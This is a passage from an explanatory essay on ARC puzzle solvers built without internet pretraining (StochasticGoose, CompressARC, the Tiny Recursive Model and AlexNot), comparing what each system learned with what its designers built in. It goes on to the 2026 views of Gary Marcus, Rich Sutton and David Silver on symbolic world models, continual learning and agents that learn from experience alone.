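Several systems have attempted ARC puzzles without pretraining on internet data. In the summer of 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation released three preview games from ARC-AGI-3 and held a competition on three private ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, was one such system, a convolutional network that learned from its own moves which actions would change the screen and chose those more often. In one public game, it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

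StochasticGoose scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). It took 255,964 actions, about 14,000 per completed level. Its designers had given it the assumption that an action is worth taking if it changes something. It did not try to find the rules or the goal, but enough varied changes will sometimes complete a level by accident. ARC Prize acknowledged that brute force could beat some preview games and set out to prevent this in later ones, so the score can't be compared with those of language models on the final set.

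Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, later changed its approach. Its 2026 entry, the prize-winning harness The Duck, uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a pretrained open model that writes and runs Python as it plays. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that its hand-crafted tools made the model play worse. For this team at least, pretraining supplied a more useful prior than the ones it wrote by hand.

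The other systems worked on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which are older sets of non-interactive puzzles. Each puzzle gives two to six pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, but all the rules draw on core knowledge such as movement, counting and sameness.

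CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu released in 2025, comes closest to learning from nothing. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle, without its answer. It applies the preference for short descriptions directly, by searching for the shortest description of the grids, counting both the information stored in the network and the corrections needed to reproduce the examples exactly. It then reads the missing grid from the result. With about 76,000 weights, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. However, Liao and Gu designed the network to treat colours as interchangeable and ignore rotations and reflections by default, and gave it operations for moving information along rows and columns.

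The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, has 7 million weights and improves its answer by passing it repeatedly through the same small network. It solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. It was trained without text on a collection of ARC-style puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles, and on about a thousand copies of each puzzle with different colours or orientations. By including these copies, Jolicoeur-Martineau supplied knowledge of which changes leave a puzzle's rule intact, much as AlphaGo Zero's designers did with the symmetries of Go.

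Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a system that writes small programs without using a neural network. It scores each program by how accurately and briefly the program accounts for the examples, then varies the better ones in a process modelled on evolution. Built-in pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide which changes it tries. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, the two together reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-3, they only sketch a design.

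| System | What it learned from | What people built in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | its own moves | convolution, and a preference for actions that change the screen | 12.58% on three private preview games |
| CompressARC | one puzzle at a time | symmetries, grid operations and a preference for short descriptions | 20% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC-style puzzles and altered copies | repeated revision, and a list of harmless alterations | about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, 8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
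| AlexNot | one puzzle at a time | core-knowledge pattern-matchers, a programming language and a search method | 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 (public) |

None of the four systems is a blank slate. The two that learn from one puzzle at a time relied on their designers to build in the structure of grids, and the Tiny Recursive Model used practice in place of some of that structure. They show that a system can infer some new rules without general pretraining, at very little cost. This isn't evidence that the same approach can find hidden goals by experiment, because only StochasticGoose had to act, and it succeeded by trying a large number of actions.

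### Marcus, Sutton and Silver in 2026

Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, responded to Astra's results on the day ARC Prize published them. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate. He called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and uses such models in some of its most impressive work, but said this reading was very tentative. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects problems in open-ended tasks outside games. He also complained that outsiders know little about how Astra works.

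Over the years, Marcus has claimed that good world models are symbolic and that much of the machinery for building them should be innate. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Astra's shorthand is symbolic, and in the Schema experiments an explicit program worked better than prose notes. Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly what Astra's designers built in, but Astra invented its shorthand as it played. A general network that learned from human text and code may well have acquired its symbols from them.

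Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* argued against building in human knowledge, has founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of new ideas. He objects that language models' weights stop changing once people start to use them. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he denied being an enemy of prior knowledge. He said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that whatever an agent has learned becomes its prior for what comes next. Future robots might start as copies of experienced ones. Javed added that any amount of pretraining is fine, provided that learning continues afterwards.

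The proposed Oak architecture is a form of meta-learning. According to *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS), every part of the agent learns continually, and the agent learns a separate step size for each weight. In the ball example, the step size determined how far one measurement could shift the starting guess. Similarly, giving most weights a tiny step size would protect old knowledge from a single new example, which can otherwise seriously damage a network. The agent is also supposed to invent its own abstractions, set itself tasks based on them, and plan with what it learns. Unlike MAML, it would do all this in one unbroken stream of experience, without a designer dividing the world into tasks.

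Sutton and his colleagues have published parts of the design, including continual backpropagation. This works like the standard method for training networks but keeps adding new units with random weights so the network doesn't lose its ability to learn. They hope to build a much better form of continual learning on it over the next couple of years. They also aim for a trillion-weight system that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current technology. MuZero learns a model and then plans with it, contrary to Sutton's claim in the same interview that the field has no examples of this, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend, though MuZero's hidden states come fairly close.

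David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. His plan goes further towards the blank slate than Sutton's. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation." The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that it had hired six people as cofounders by September. One is Junhyuk Oh, who was first author on the work on discovered learning rules and will run reinforcement learning at the company.

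Silver has shown that agents can reach superhuman play without human examples, can learn a model of a game well enough to plan with it, and can use a learning rule that another network discovered. All of this happened in environments that people built and that gave a clear reward. Ineffable has announced no results that extend this work to knowledge in general. Its investors say the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Whoever builds that world decides which tasks the agent meets and what counts as success, so some human knowledge will enter through the environment even if none goes into the network. Sutton and Javed object to simulated worlds for roughly this reason. They argue that the real world is far more complex than any simulator and that people would have to keep correcting the simulator, so an agent should learn its own from experience.
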